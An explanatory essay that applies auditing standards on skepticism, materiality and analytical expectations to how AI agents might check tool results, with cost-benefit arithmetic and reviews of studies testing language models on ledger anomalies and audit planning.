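Auditing is a useful test of what people can write down, because its standards identify where an auditor must use judgment. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires professional skepticism throughout an audit, and defines it as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to possible error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. The IAASB (2025) used the same definition in guidance on its newer standards.

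Some of this is easy to turn into rules. For instance, auditors should notice when two pieces of evidence conflict, or when the only support for an important figure is one easily faked document. A harness could search an agent's list of sources for both.

Skeptical auditors may still accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, in which case they must investigate. They may also consider managers' past honesty, but can't accept weaker evidence because of it. An agent could treat a tool with a good record the same way. However, the auditing standard doesn't list everything that counts as a reason for doubt, and much of an auditor's skill is in recognizing those reasons. A general instruction to check results, like the one Kraishan tested, doesn't list them either.

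ISA 200 also lets the auditor decide when there is enough evidence. It calls the assessment of risk a matter of judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". But the auditor has to document significant judgments well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand them, so others can review decisions that nobody could have derived from a rule. Judgment also can't justify a decision that the facts and evidence don't support.

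How skeptical an auditor is may depend on the circumstances. The Center for Audit Quality, an American organization, calls applying skepticism "inherently judgment-based and situational" in *The Role of the Auditor* (2025), and points to behavioral and environmental factors that affect it. Kahneman and Klein also note that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

The CAQ recommends guides and practice scenarios. Scenarios could help because a trainer can reveal the answer the same afternoon, while feedback on real fraud is slow. But trainees know that a scenario probably contains a problem, whereas auditors can go a long time without meeting a fraud. The nurses' course shows that teachers can pass on cues once they have identified them. It spread widely among nurses, though Kahneman and Klein don't report whether its graduates detected more infections. Neither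 example proves that training makes auditors more skeptical in their daily work, and both suggest teaching particular cues rather than a general attitude.

### Materiality

Materiality, the auditor's threshold for errors that matter to readers, is a concept from financial reporting. ICAEW's *Materiality in the audit of financial statements* explains that ISA 320, the auditing standard on materiality, describes the concept's characteristics without defining it. Under ISA 200, an error can be material because of its size, its nature or both.

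The supplier example shows why an error's size isn't enough to judge whether it matters. The missing €19,500 is 19% of the true total, so almost any reader would care. The €1,200 under the wrong supplier is just over 1%. A check that ignored errors below 5% of the total, or €5,175, would miss it, even though it could lead the company to pay supplier A twice. The lapsed safety certificate has no amount, but it might determine whether supplier A can work for the company.

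Small errors can also add up. If an agent ignored every error below €5,000, three errors of €3,000 in the same direction would put its total out by €9,000. Auditors therefore work to a lower threshold, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors that are small or undetected. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* says that setting it "is not a simple mechanical calculation". But a 2017 review by Britain's audit regulator found that most of the firms it examined used between 50% and 75% of overall materiality, with lower percentages for riskier companies. A program could apply any percentage in that range, but the auditor has to decide how risky the company is.

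### Expecting a figure before seeing it

Auditors also test a figure by working out roughly what it should be, a method covered by ISA 520. The version issued by Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires the auditor to evaluate the reliability of the data behind the expectation, develop the expectation, and judge whether it is precise enough to reveal a material error. Britain's FRC published the same requirement.

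The calculation can be simple. The AUASB gives the example of a company with a known number of employees on fixed pay. If 40 employees each earn €3,000 a month, the monthly payroll should be €120,000, and an agent could work this out before opening the payroll file.

The order matters because a number that people have just seen tends to influence their own estimates, an effect called anchoring. Kahneman and Klein describe asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000. They would expect the two groups' own estimates of the price to differ by about $35,000. The nurse who hears a colleague's dose before calculating it is open to the same influence. Kraishan's added line asked agents whether a result was what they had expected, but only after the result had arrived. If an agent writes down its expectation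 before the result arrives, the result can't change what it wrote.

In the supplier example, suppose that past months averaged 124 payments of about €830 each. The agent would expect about €103,000 for March and notice that €84,000 was 18% below that. If the monthly total often rose or fell by €25,000, the same expectation would be too imprecise to reveal a €19,500 error. The agent can calculate how much past totals varied, but it can't decide whether its expectation is precise enough until somebody tells it what size of error matters.

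### Deciding whether to check

Every check costs something, so an agent also has to decide which results to check. Suppose that 2% of tool results contain a silent fault. A check detects 60% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 25% of correct results. The check costs €0.50, and following up a false alarm costs €5. On average, the check pays for itself if

fault rate × detection rate × cost of a fault > cost of checking + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

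The right side is €0.50 + 0.98 × 0.25 × €5, or about €1.73 per result. If an undetected fault costs €500, the left side is 0.02 × 0.60 × €500 = €6, so the check is well worth making. If a fault costs €100, the check saves only €1.20, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even when a fault costs about €144.

Among 1,000 results, the check catches 12 of the 20 faults but also flags 245 of the 980 correct results, so only about 5% of its alarms are real. The false alarms account for 71% of the cost. Reducing the false alarm rate from 25% to 5% would lower the break-even point from €144 to €62, while raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would lower it only to €96.

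Auditors pay less attention to the risk of rejecting accurate accounts than to the risk of accepting inaccurate ones. ISA 200 defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error. It excludes the risk of objecting to accurate accounts, which it describes as "ordinarily insignificant". That may be reasonable for an auditor, whose client will object and produce more evidence, but an agent that wrongly rejects a payments tool's result will get no objection from the tool.

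The harness can measure some of the inputs. It can record how long checks and follow-ups take, plant faults to estimate the detection rate, and run the check on results known to be correct to estimate the false alarm rate. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, so whoever designs them has to know the tool.

The fault rate is harder to measure because the number of alarms barely depends on it. At a fault rate of 2%, the check flags 25.7% of results. At 4%, it would flag 26.4%, which is only seven more alarms per 1,000 results, and chance alone typically changes the count by about 14. Measuring the fault rate therefore requires verifying a random sample against an independent source. At a 2% fault rate, a sample of 500 would contain about ten faults, enough for a rough estimate.

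An agent can't learn from the tool how much harm a fault would cause, because that depends on how people use the answer. Even if the agent learned how much similar errors had cost the company in the past, it would still need to know whether the March report is for a casual discussion or a tax return. The calculation therefore depends on a judgment about materiality, however carefully the agent measures everything else.

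The formula also assumes that a detected fault does no harm and ignores the cost of following up real alarms, which would add €0.06 per result. More importantly, it uses averages, but an agent doesn't have to treat all results alike. If one in five lists whose length equals the page limit were incomplete, and the other inputs were unchanged, checking such a list would cost €1.50 and save €12, even if a fault cost only €100. A person who knows which results are suspicious can make an expensive check worthwhile by using it only on those.

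### Language models and unusual ledger entries

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can make judgments of this kind in a company's books. Auditors select ledger entries for a closer look using fixed rules called journal entry tests, which tend to select far too many. As alternatives to these rules, the study tried six language models and Isolation Forest, a standard program that looks for records unlike the rest. The main test used 5,000 entries from a simulated company, 50 of which were anomalous.

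| Method | Anomalies flagged, out of 50 | Normal entries flagged, out of 4,950 | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal entry tests | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |

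The last column follows from the counts. The paper's precision figures are higher, apparently because they average the results for anomalous and normal entries.

All six models raised fewer false alarms than the rules, but three raised more than Isolation Forest. The results also varied unpredictably. A 22-billion-parameter Mistral model raised about 59 times as many false alarms as the 8-billion-parameter one. A company would have to test a particular model on its own data before relying on it.

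Mistral 8B had the best result. At €5 per false alarm, it would save €4,650 compared with the rules, but it missed two anomalies that the rules caught. Leaving aside the cost of running each method, Mistral 8B is the better choice only if a missed anomaly costs less than €2,325 on average.

Kadir and colleagues also used a real company's ledger. Nobody had confirmed which of its entries were wrong, so they treated the results of rule-based journal entry tests as the correct answers. Gemma 7B flagged 256 of the 329 entries that the rules had selected and only 32 others. This shows that the model could largely reproduce the rules' selections, not that its judgment was better. If it had flagged a real error that the rules missed, the scoring would have counted that as a false positive.

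The models also relied on ordinary software for something to compare each entry with. On the real ledger, the prompt included summary statistics and Isolation Forest's classification of each entry. When the researchers removed the classifications, Gemma 7B's false alarms rose from 32 to 1,973. When they removed the statistics as well, Gemma 2B found 23 of the selected entries, compared with 323 under the full prompt.

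### Three models plan an audit

Recognizing an odd entry is a narrower task than deciding what could go wrong in a company and how much it would matter. Helen Pierpoint of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) tested Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 on the broader task in *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025). Pierpoint gave them the accounts of an invented luxury retailer and asked for a risk assessment and a materiality figure. The case contained several warning signs, such as higher profit margins despite lower sales and the departure of many finance staff.

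Copilot didn't treat revenue as a risk area, although auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud there. Claude mentioned the presumption but didn't explain why it considered some risks significant and others not. Grok did better, linking each risk to the relevant standard and to the claims in the accounts that the risk affected. All three rounded at least one percentage incorrectly.

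The models' materiality figures differed widely. Claude used 5% of profit before tax, and Copilot used 0.75% of revenue. For a company with revenue of €100 million and profit before tax of €8 million, Claude's method would give €400,000 and Copilot's €750,000, so an error of €500,000 would be material only under Claude's. Pierpoint found Claude's reasons well grounded in the standard and Copilot's vague.

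One model also treated the risk of error as low because the company had used the same auditor for a long time. It did not account for the possibility that a new finance director and high staff turnover had weakened the company's controls. Neither fact is alarming alone, but an experienced auditor would probably consider them together.

Pierpoint concludes that people are needed to interpret the output and choose the threshold, partly because the models disagreed. That disagreement is weak evidence, because she didn't give the same case to human auditors, who might have disagreed too. The models also overlooked important things, which is stronger evidence, but catching some of them wouldn't take much tacit judgment. A checklist could include the presumed fraud risk, and code could round the percentages. The models also couldn't interview managers or watch people work, as auditors must, so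 they lacked information as well as judgment.

The trial covered one invented company and models from 2025. Tests from 2026 show similarly mixed results. For instance, the FinBalance models were much better at finding contradictions that arithmetic exposes than those that require knowledge of tax rules.

A physics test showed a comparable weakness. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a group of models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. The discovery was a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal from such a large black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

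The limit on a neutron star's mass is a published fact, so a model that misses it doesn't necessarily lack tacit knowledge. The prompt was also for a paper rather than a check. A model can have information and still not mention it when the task is focused on something else, as happened when balancing feedback distracted the FinBalance models from contradictory documents. This also makes the result worrying, because an agent usually encounters a wrong tool result while doing another task.

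### Whether models can learn this judgment

The case for learning from data is older than language models. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to decide which of two diagnoses fitted each patient. Without needing the clinicians to explain their decisions, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg calculated how much weight each one gave to each of 11 scores, and used those weights in formulas to predict new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because the clinicians applied their own judgment inconsistently.

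A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas and other mechanical methods did better than human judges in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms for approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and the warning signs are weak. Silent faults can also be rare, so people who look for them may have little chance to develop intuition, while a program can learn from the records of many companies.

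But Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs, including similar past cases, a reliable measure of the right answer, and conditions that won't soon change. An agent's checks on a frequently used payments tool could meet these requirements if someone reconciled the tool's results with the bank's records and saved the outcomes. Checks on a tool the agent was using for the first time wouldn't meet them, nor would checks for fraud that nobody had uncovered. People lack feedback in those cases too, so their intuition may deserve no more trust than the model's.

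The opposing view is that data can't replace membership of a profession. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts, and that language models have no such experience. They accept that models usually repeat mainstream science correctly, because it dominates the technical material on the internet. But there is no such mainstream for a company's payment list, where accountants may know that one supplier always sends two invoices in March even though no public text mentions it.

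Collins isn't a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. Evidently a person can learn a profession's judgment by talking with its members, without doing their job. That supports Collins's claim that contact with a community matters, but it also means a model might learn accountants' judgment if the accountants it works with correct it enough. Nobody has shown how much correction that would take.

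Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers seem to know the limits of their expertise, and suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error help them recognize those limits. An agent doesn't lose a license or a reputation when it is wrong. Its developers can penalize errors during training if someone notices them, and this may teach the agent to decline questions it can't answer.

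Accountability also determines who may decide. ISA 200 describes professional judgment as the judgment of an auditor with relevant training, knowledge and experience, so by that definition a program couldn't exercise it even if it were always right. The definition means that an identifiable person answers for the decision, which the user of an agent may also want, but it doesn't show how well a model can judge.

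For materiality, the two issues are hard to separate, because the right threshold partly depends on what the people affected are willing to accept. A model could learn to predict the limit a company's owners would choose, but the owners could still change their minds. In the supplier example, the agent can ask what the March report is for and how large an error would change the decision before it starts work. Recording €1,200 under the wrong supplier may not matter if the user wants a rough figure for next month's budget, but if the user plans to pay outstanding bills from the list, the agent should contact both suppliers first.
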